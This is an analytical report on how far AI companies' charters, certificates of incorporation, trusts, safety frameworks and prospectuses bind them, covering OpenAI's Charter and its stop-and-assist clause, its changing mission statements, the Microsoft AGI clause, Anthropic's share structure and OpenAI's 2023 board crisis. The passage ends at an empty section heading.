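# Charters and governance disclosures of AI companies: what they promise and how far they bind

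## What do AI companies publish about their purpose and governance?

Frontier AI companies are the few firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude), Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). All of them publish some statement of their purpose beyond making money. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic says its purpose is to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity.

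AI companies state their purpose in very different kinds of documents. A company can rewrite a web page in an afternoon, but changing the purpose in its founding legal document requires a vote and sometimes the consent of another body. Companies also publish governance disclosures, which describe who decides, by what rules, and what they decided. How far a purpose statement or disclosure binds a company depends first on which document it is in.

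### The kinds of document

A mission statement is the shortest of these texts, a sentence or two on what the organisation exists to do. Management usually writes it. If it appears only in publicity, management can also change it, and nobody can enforce it. But the same statement may also appear in a document with more legal weight. American nonprofits describe their mission in a yearly public tax return, such as the 2024 *Form 990* of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Anthropic is not a nonprofit and has no such yearly duty, as the programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes.

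A charter is a statement of principles. OpenAI published its Charter in 2018 and says it first took comments from people inside and outside the company. The text has no amendment procedure and names nobody who may enforce it.

Corporate lawyers also use "charter" to mean the legal document that creates a company. Anthropic used the word in this sense when it wrote that it had amended its "corporate charter" to create a new class of stock. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI uses both senses, with "OpenAI Charter" in one paragraph and "PBC Delaware charter" in another. From here on, "Charter" means only the statement of principles, and "certificate of incorporation", the statutory name, means the legal document.

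A company's founders and their lawyers write its certificate of incorporation and file it with a state, usually Delaware. The certificate sets the company's purpose, share classes and voting rules. Under *Del. Code 8, § 104* (2016), the term includes every later filing that amends the original, so a reader needs the whole series. Once a company has sold stock, the board proposes amendments and the stockholders vote on them; a committee of directors generally cannot amend the certificate by itself. Stockholders can sue over a breach, and the state's attorney general can sue if the company is a nonprofit. Anyone can ask Delaware for a copy, and Zach Stein-Perlman did so for Anthropic, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Willison found in those copies that Anthropic's stated purpose changed from developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological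 improvement of humanity" in 2021 to developing it for humanity's long-term benefit in later versions.

Bylaws are a company's internal rules on meetings, officers and committees. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 109. Bylaws* (2023), stockholders have the power to change the bylaws once the company has sold stock. The company may give its directors the same power, but it cannot take the power away from stockholders. The bylaws may not contradict the certificate of incorporation. Stockholders can ask a court to enforce the bylaws.

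Unlike the other companies, Anthropic also has a trust agreement, which governs the trustees who choose most of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who helped draft the agreement, explains that the trustees can agree changes with the stockholders, and that a large enough majority of stockholders can make changes without the trustees. The company and groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the agreement, but outsiders cannot. A trust of this kind also needs no public filing, so outsiders depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish about it.

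A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for (such as help with biological weapons or autonomous hacking) and what it will do when a model has them. The developer writes the framework and can revise it. For years, outsiders could do little about a breach except complain. Since January 2026, a California statute, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties if they don't.

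Voluntary pledges to governments result from talks between officials and companies. The two most relevant here are the commitments that the White House announced in July 2023 and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024, whose signatories promised to publish safety frameworks. A single company cannot rewrite the shared text, but it can stop honouring it, and the government has no contract under which to sue.

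The last type is the securities prospectus, in which a company describes itself to investors before selling them shares. In the United States, it forms part of a registration statement on Form S-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reviews. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), it filed publicly on 26 October. A company writes its own prospectus and must correct it when the facts change. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements, and the SEC can act too.

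That liability makes a prospectus one of the most trustworthy descriptions of who controls a company, but it is weak as a promise. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic tells investors that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests. Investors who have read this warning will find it hard to complain if the company puts its mission first, but the warning does not oblige the company to do so.

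### Who controls a company

A board of directors oversees a corporation and chooses its chief executive. Ordinarily, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. When Anthropic explained why it wanted a different arrangement, it noted that only stockholders have these rights.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve or for a stated purpose. In a conventional company, they owe it mostly to the stockholders. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit owe their duties to the organisation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, according to the agreement with the California Attorney General. OpenAI also declared in its Charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. This is legally odd because humanity has no standing, the right to bring a particular claim to court.

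A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public benefit. Anthropic and OpenAI Group, OpenAI's operating company, are both Delaware PBCs. The form probably gives directors more freedom than it takes away. Anthropic called this freedom "legal latitude" and added that the form does not make directors accountable to anyone besides stockholders. Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, under the Delaware Statutes section *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title*.

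Under nonprofit control, a charity, rather than investors, chooses a company's board. The OpenAI Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group when the company finished restructuring in October 2025, slightly less than Microsoft's roughly 27%. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

A company can issue classes of shares with unequal votes, which lets people control it without owning most of it. This is becoming more common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Anthropic plans five classes. A single Class F share, owned by an entity of the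 seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the general vote however many shares the public buys. Someone who bought a tenth of all the Class A shares, the kind on sale to the public, would therefore have just under 5% of that vote. A single Class T share lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board.

Share class letters have no standard meaning across companies. OpenAI's Class N stock gives the Foundation its power over the board, while Anthropic's Class N stock, whose holders include Amazon and Google, carries no voting rights except those required by law.

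Releasing a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, is a different kind of openness from disclosing governance. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot recall it. A company that discloses its governance tells outsiders how it makes decisions about a model it keeps to itself, and it can later change those decisions.

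### How a text can affect conduct

A legal duty is the most direct way to bind a company to its mission. The 2025 memorandum requires OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation to make directors consider only the mission, and not any stockholder's financial interest, on questions of safety and security. A director who weighs revenue against a safety measure would then be in breach, regardless of the chief executive's view. But the rule only limits what directors may consider, so two honest directors could apply it and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

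The power to elect and remove directors does not depend on a court, and it may influence directors even if it is never used, because they have a reason to listen to whoever can remove them. The Anthropic trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it can elect and remove the directors who could. Popular AI notes that in the S-1 Anthropic expressly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. No share structure settles in advance whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, and Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, says investors should test whether it would.

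Staff and recruits can hold a company to its words when courts cannot. In its prospectus, Anthropic presents its mission as an advantage in hiring and lists drift away from it among the risks to its culture, according to the Greek outlet newmoney (*Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*). The hiring advantage is the company's own claim, though false statements in a prospectus carry liability. Anthropic's founding is an example of staff acting on a disagreement about purpose, and of the limits of that pressure. Its seven founders left OpenAI to build a rival with more emphasis on safety, and OpenAI carried on without them.

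Reputation with customers and the press is harder to assess. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a company has commercial reasons to be careful and hardly needs a promise. The promise matters when customers instead want the product sooner or with fewer restrictions. Investors may add to this pressure. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that Anthropic's PBC status could lead some of them to discount the stock. The article also rates that status as more significant than Google's old motto "Don't be evil" or OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. This seems right about the motto, which gave nobody a claim or a vote, but doubtful about the Foundation, which can replace OpenAI Group's whole board.

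Finally, a nonbinding text can gain force when someone with power copies it into a law or a contract. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, published after OpenAI's restructuring, reports that OpenAI first proposed a structure in which its charitable mission would not take precedence over commercial goals. The attorneys general of California and Delaware then required the company to write the mission into OpenAI Group's certificate. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the agreements left the nonprofit with a veto on new model releases. In the same negotiation, OpenAI agreed only to publish its 2018 Charter.

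### Four tests

Four questions help sort these texts: whether the text sets a definite trigger (a condition that the company's supporters and critics could agree had occurred), who can amend it, whether outsiders can see a breach, and who can enforce it.

In its Charter, OpenAI commits to "avoid enabling uses of AI or AGI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power". This commitment is vague and has no definite trigger, since OpenAI decides what is undue. OpenAI can also rewrite it without notifying California's attorney general, because the Charter is not among the texts whose amendment requires notice. Outsiders can see many of the uses OpenAI permits, but they could argue for years about whether any of them is a breach. Nobody has a clear right to enforce the commitment. The attorney general might try, because the memorandum describes the Charter as the principles by which the company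 will carry out its mission, but OpenAI could reply that it agreed only to publish the Charter.

The most precise passage in the Charter is the stop-and-assist clause, which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and help it instead. OpenAI offered a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which is much more precise than "unduly". But OpenAI would estimate that chance itself and judge whether the other project shared its values. Outsiders could see that OpenAI was still competing, but not whether its staff had privately put a rival's chances above one half. The clause is also no harder to amend and no easier to enforce than the vague sentence containing "unduly", since both are in the same document. The rival would have the most to gain from enforcing the clause, but it is not a party to the Charter.

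For comparison, OpenAI's nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in OpenAI Group's mission. This clause passes all four tests. Its trigger is definite, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The mission is stated in a certificate on file with Delaware, so a change without notice would be discovered, and the attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. However, the clause secures only three weeks' warning.

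The table lists what each company has published. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI's S-1 of June 2026 was confidential, so it is not yet a public document. For Google DeepMind and xAI, the legal documents and prospectus listed are those of a parent company.

| Company | Purpose or principles | Legal documents on control | Safety framework (first version) | Pledges to governments | Prospectus |
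|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Charter, 2018 | Certificates; memorandum with California, 2025 | Preparedness Framework, 2023 | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 | Confidential draft, June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Mission statement, also in its certificate | Certificate; published account of the trust | Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 | Public filing, October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI Principles, 2018 | Certificate and bylaws of Alphabet, Google's parent | Frontier Safety Framework, 2024 | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 | Google, 2004 |
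| Meta | Mission statement | Certificate and bylaws | Frontier AI Framework, 2025 | White House 2023, Seoul 2024 | As Facebook, 2012 |
| xAI | Mission statement | Those of SpaceX | Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Seoul 2024 | SpaceX, 2026 |

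## What did OpenAI's Charter promise, and what became of it?

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, the year before it launched a commercial subsidiary. The Charter is about a page long and opens with the mission and the definition of AGI. It adds that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes a blunter version from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The Charter's commitments follow under four headings.

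### The four headings

OpenAI can rewrite any clause of the Charter by itself, but the legal backing for the Charter as a whole has changed. The Charter was not a contract, but before the restructuring of October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's commercial arm, which was a contract, put the mission and the Charter's principles ahead of "any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*.

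Since then, the Charter's standing has depended on what OpenAI promised two attorneys general. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed to publish the Charter. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a stronger commitment, that the new company will use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter one of the key concessions the office won, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). The campaigners add that the stop-and-assist clause would legally bind the company only if it were in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. The memorandum and the Delaware announcement both identify the Charter by its web address, which leaves it unclear whether OpenAI would break its commitments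 by editing the page.

Under "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI commits to use its influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, declares its duty to humanity, and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders. The deployment commitment has no definite trigger until somebody agrees that AGI exists. The conflicts commitment applies now, and outsiders can see some of the facts. Not For Private Gain noted in November 2025 that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of the company it controls. But the promise covers only conflicts that could compromise broad benefit, and OpenAI can answer that this overlap doesn't.

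In the section "Long-term safety", OpenAI first commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe and to promoting the adoption of that research by other developers. It does not specify how much staff, money or computing power it will devote to this. Outsiders can read OpenAI's published safety research, but they cannot tell from it whether the company is doing enough. The rest of the section is the stop-and-assist clause.

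Under "Technical leadership", OpenAI says it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Anyone can roughly check this commitment by comparing OpenAI's models with its rivals'. Investors would have wanted it anyway, so nobody needs to enforce it. But it is in tension with the stop-and-assist clause, because a company that believes it must lead to do good always has a reason to doubt that it should stop.

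The last heading, "Cooperative orientation", covers cooperating with research and policy institutions and providing public goods. OpenAI cited publishing most of its research as a current example, but said in the same sentence that it expected to publish less in the future. The later decline in publishing is therefore hardly a breach of the Charter.

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI said it included the stop-and-assist clause because it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". When several developers are close to AGI, any of them that pauses for more testing risks falling behind. The leader can take longer if one of its rivals drops out and helps it.

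The clause applies when "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements and says only that a typical trigger "might be" a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

OpenAI would judge each of these conditions itself. "Value-aligned" presumably means that the other project shares OpenAI's mission, but the Charter doesn't define the term. "Safety-conscious" was hard to test in 2018, when no developer had a safety framework. Every leading competitor now publishes one. A rival could cite its framework as evidence that it is safety-conscious, but OpenAI could reply that publishing a framework is different from following it.

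Closeness is even harder to judge, because OpenAI would have to estimate a competitor's odds of succeeding at something nobody has done before, largely from the models the competitor has released. The competitor's most advanced work would be secret, and if it wanted OpenAI's help, it would have a reason to exaggerate its progress.

OpenAI also did not specify what the duty requires. To "stop competing" might mean halting the training of larger models or withdrawing ChatGPT from sale, and to assist might mean lending researchers, computing power or money. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose any information on how it would carry out the clause.

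The new corporate structure does not obviously prevent OpenAI from keeping this promise. Whether to leave a dangerous race would plausibly count as a safety question, and on safety questions OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission. They could therefore stop competing without considering the cost to stockholders. But no provision requires them to consider whether to stop.

### The argument that the time had come

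In March 2026 an essay argued that OpenAI had reached the point at which it should stop. daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race* summarises the argument. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had made predictions that put AGI roughly two years away, and public leaderboards, which rank models by performance, placed OpenAI's best models behind those of Anthropic and Google. The essay concludes that if AGI is that close and others are ahead, the charter's typical trigger for stopping has occurred.

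The argument is strong on timing, because OpenAI cannot consistently tell investors and the public that AGI is near while treating the clause as relevant only in the distant future. OpenAI would also struggle to say that no rival is safety-conscious, because Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to put more emphasis on safety.

The step from "AGI is near and others lead" to "one rival has a better-than-even chance" is weaker. If there is a 60% chance that somebody builds AGI within two years, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are equally likely to be first, each has a 20% chance of being first, far below the clause's better-than-even threshold. The essay's argument is stronger if "success" means building AGI at all. The leading developers use similar methods and hardware, so if one succeeds within two years, the others may well too, and all three could have better-than-even odds. But OpenAI would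 then be among them, and the clause covers only a project that gets close before OpenAI does.

Leaderboards are also poor evidence of who will reach AGI first, because the order changes quickly. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that OpenAI reportedly declared an internal "code red" in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat it on benchmarks. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting near-perfect scores for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on several of the hardest tests. If OpenAI had withdrawn in March because of its ranking, it would have left a race that it could claim to lead six months later.

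OpenAI has other ways to decline. It wrote that the typical trigger "might be" the two-year one, so it can propose another. It can say that a rival does not share its values. It also needs a willing partner for a case-by-case agreement, and a deal in which one market leader agrees with another to stop competing could raise antitrust problems.

The essay establishes that the clause has become relevant and that OpenAI ought to be able to say what would trigger it, but not that OpenAI has breached it. The Charter does not require OpenAI to announce that it has considered the question, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI weighed the clause and declined to act on it or never looked at it.

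### Altman's principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a second statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), under its chief executive's name. It lists five: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The table sets the Charter's commitments beside the closest passages in the new text.

| Charter, 2018 | Principles, 2026 |
|---|---|
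| AGI should benefit all of humanity; defines AGI | Same mission; no definition of AGI |
| Mission also fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others succeed | No equivalent; says no AI lab can ensure a good future alone |
| Use influence over AGI for the benefit of all; avoid unduly concentrating power | Resist the consolidation of power; key decisions through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone |
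| Primary fiduciary duty to humanity; minimise conflicts of interest | No equivalent |
| Do the research that makes AGI safe and spread its adoption | Make safe systems and continue technical alignment work; build society-wide defences |
| Stop competing with, and assist, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | No equivalent; expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts before going further |
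| Stay at the cutting edge of capabilities | Build huge amounts of infrastructure and make AI cheap and easy to use |
| Cooperate with other institutions; provide public goods, including research | Work with companies and governments on new risks; use the Foundation's resources |
| No equivalent | Give users as much autonomy as OpenAI reasonably can |
| No procedure for amendment | Be transparent about when, how and why principles change |

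Altman dropped the commitments that would have constrained OpenAI most, including the promise to stop competing, the duty to humanity and the promise about conflicts of interest. Much of what he added describes what OpenAI already does or wants to do, such as buying large amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* presents the list partly as a rationale for such moves. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a shift from the long-term risks of AGI to the social and political effects of AI today. That is a fair description of the emphasis, though Altman does discuss engineered pathogens and cyberattacks.

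The passage on collaboration comes closest to replacing the stop-and-assist clause. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is broader than the old clause in one respect, because it could apply when OpenAI is in the lead. But it is much vaguer, because Altman does not specify what would trigger such a period or say that OpenAI would stop competing with anyone.

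Under "adaptability", Altman says OpenAI must be prepared to update its positions as it learns. For example, he says it may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, meaning it would give users less freedom in order to protect society. His promise to be transparent about changes does better than most of the Charter on two of the four tests, because a change of principles is a definite event and outsiders can see whether OpenAI explains it. But OpenAI can drop this promise too, and nobody has a clear right to enforce it. The post itself is a doubtful start on transparency, since Altman does not mention the Charter or explain why the stop-and-assist clause has no counterpart.

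The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, where OpenAI introduces it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI’s mission". In September, Tech Trenches still treated its definition of AGI as current. Yet in its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) says that the five new principles guide its work. Neither statement of principles has a rule on which prevails if they conflict. OpenAI could hardly take the Charter down without breaking its agreement with California, so most likely the Charter stays formally in place while the company works from the newer text.

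OpenAI's latest statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, fits that reading. In it, Altman and Brockman propose a starting point for shared safety standards and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. But they also credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. In 2018, OpenAI worried that competition would leave too little time for safety.

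### The mission in the tax filings

It took years for the sentence that opens both statements of principles to appear in OpenAI's tax returns. *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the mission description from each return for 2016 to 2024. Willison notes that the Internal Revenue Service can use this description to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its mission and deserves its tax exemption.

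In 2016 OpenAI described its goal as advancing digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, spread the benefits widely and share its plans openly. The later returns changed this text step by step:

- For 2018, OpenAI removed the sentence about working as part of a larger community and sharing its plans.
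- For 2020, it cut "as a whole" after "humanity".
- For 2021, it replaced helping the world build safe AI with developing and deploying safe AI itself.
- For 2022, it added the word "safely", so that its mission was to build AI "that safely benefits humanity".
- For 2024, it cut everything except one sentence, that its mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

The removal of "safely" from the 2024 version of OpenAI's mission statement drew the most attention. In the texts that Gioino (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the word appears only in 2022 and 2023, although she writes that it was in every earlier filing. The texts also show six different wordings, which makes five changes rather than the six in her title. Every filing from 2016 to 2023 did refer to "safe AI technology", so the 2024 version was the first without any mention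 of safety.

Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, says it signals that OpenAI gives profit a higher priority than safety. He also argues that the boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety when neither the Foundation's mission nor OpenAI Group's mentions it. OpenAI, as quoted by Gioino, says its words and approach changed "to serve the same goal".

The new sentence is weak evidence that OpenAI's views changed in 2024, because OpenAI had used it in the Charter six years earlier. But in the Charter a page of safety commitments followed it, and in the tax return it appears alone. Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger, because OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission on safety questions, and the mission as now worded does not mention safety. The Delaware Department of Justice partly makes up for this omission by describing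 the nonprofit's mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The attorney general represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries in Delaware, so her reading would carry some weight in a dispute.

OpenAI also removed the phrase about financial return in 2024, which may matter more than removing "safely". "Safely" had appeared in two tax returns. The phrase about financial return had survived every revision since 2016 and was the only part of the text that described how OpenAI differed from an ordinary company.

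### The Microsoft AGI clause

For almost seven years, a good deal of money depended on the Charter's central term, AGI. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, its main investor. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Excluding AGI from the licence had a public purpose. OpenAI had said that its nonprofit would govern AGI, and *Not For Private Gain* points out that the exclusion left OpenAI free not to commercialise it.

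The Charter's definition of AGI was a poor basis for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The companies could disagree indefinitely about which work is economically valuable, how much of it counts as "most", and how well a system must perform to beat humans at it. They also had opposite interests, since declaring AGI would let OpenAI regain control of its technology at Microsoft's expense.

According to press reports that Willison cites, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. This test was far more definite than the Charter's wording, but it measured profit rather than ability. A system could outperform people at most jobs and still fall short if competition kept prices low, and a narrower product might qualify if it sold extremely well.

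In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Not For Private Gain notes that Microsoft's licence no longer excluded AGI by this point, so the provision had largely lost its public purpose. In February 2026 the two companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged.

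OpenAI and Microsoft ended the arrangement on 27 April 2026, the day after Altman published his principles. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and it is hard to read it any other way.

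While it lasted, the clause did better on the tests of trigger and enforcement than anything in the Charter, because it had a definite trigger, at least from 2023, and Microsoft could sue under the contract. But outsiders learned its terms only from leaks and short announcements, and the two companies could amend it whenever both agreed. Although the exclusion of AGI was meant to protect humanity, only the two companies were parties to the contract.

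Four months later, OpenAI's leaders could discuss AGI without financial consequences. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He added that he personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI. Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel.

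OpenAI did not show at the launch that Astra meets the Charter's definition. Tech Trenches notes that the company left out results on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations and the closest thing it has to a measure of what the Charter describes. A high score would not have proved that Astra meets the definition, because GDPval consists of single tasks and most jobs involve months of connected work, but it would have been more relevant than scores in mathematics and puzzles.

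Only days earlier, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called AGI at best "an irrelevant marketing term", as Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* recounts. The disagreement affects the stop-and-assist clause. If Brockman is right, the clause has lapsed, because no other project can now come close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The clause depends on a term too poorly defined to use if Altman is right.

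## Who controls OpenAI, and has that control been used?

Formally, a nonprofit board has controlled OpenAI since its founding in 2015. The board used that control against management most clearly in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman as chief executive and took him back five days later. OpenAI has since changed its structure in negotiations with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, and the nonprofit's powers are now narrower than those it used in 2023.

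### The nonprofit and its capped-profit company

OpenAI started as a Delaware nonprofit funded by donations. It had no owners, its directors chose their own successors, and its donors had no vote, so the main outside check on the board was the state attorneys general, who supervise charities.

Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI wanted, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit was entitled to everything above the caps. Apart from that, the nonprofit's share of the company was about 2%, according to 2023 press reports that Not For Private Gain cites.

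Investors in the subsidiary bought a claim on its profits but no say in who ran it. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim to about 49% of the profits, according to The Decoder, yet it had no board seat in November 2023. The nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control, so it could make the subsidiary's business decisions directly, whereas an ordinary controlling stockholder mostly elects directors and leaves those decisions to them.

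### The removal and return of Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive without consent from anyone outside the board. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. Microsoft learned of it only shortly before the public did.

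The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example. Toner gave some in a podcast interview in May 2024, six months after Altman's return. She said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

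Investors had no vote, but they could pressure the board in other ways. Reuters reported on 20 November that some were considering suing the directors. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, recounts that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft. Sutskever signed it three days after voting for the dismissal. Many of the staff also expected to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that deal in doubt.

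The board still had its legal powers and could have refused to give in. But if the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled a company with few employees, while Altman continued the same research at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control. For directors who distrusted Altman, that was arguably worse than having him back. The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, at first without a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

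The new directors commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024, but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board removed Altman because it had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The reviewers found that the board had acted within its discretion, but too quickly, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They also concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This only weakly vindicates him, because a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct doesn't require it. Altman rejoined the board when OpenAI published the summary.

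Later testimony supports the finding about trust. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors before the dismissal. When the case went to trial in 2026, former directors testified that Altman had misled them, according to Gioino. They had an interest in defending their decision, although they were under oath. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May, but the verdict did not settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because the case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit.

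The review's distinction between trust and safety is less clear than it looks, because outside directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about a model's risks. If they cannot believe what he tells them about safety processes, as Toner said was the case with Altman, they cannot oversee safety, even if no particular product worries them.

### Did the structure fail, or did the board?

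On one reading, the structure could never have worked. The nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make employees stay, and their financial stakes gave them much the same interests as the investors. Microsoft had the money and computing power to hire them all. Public Citizen, an American consumer advocacy group, reaches a similar conclusion in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, which argues that the whole enterprise has been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023. The group's co-president, Robert Weissman, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control is "illusory", since there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business.

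On the other reading, the board had enough power and used it badly. It surprised its largest investor and named an interim chief executive, Mira Murati, who soon joined the campaign to bring Altman back. It asked hundreds of people to accept a popular leader's dismissal without giving them a reason. The directors had 52 pages of reasons, and some of the staff might have hesitated if they had seen them.

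Weissman's claim goes too far, because dismissing the chief executive was an attempt to impose the board's judgement, and it succeeded for a few days. The board's secrecy made its position much worse, but the structural reading explains more, since Microsoft's offer and the employees' stakes would have existed even if the directors had explained themselves well. The events of November 2023 don't reveal how the staff would react if directors showed them that a particular model was dangerous, because the directors never made such a case.

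### The 2025 restructuring

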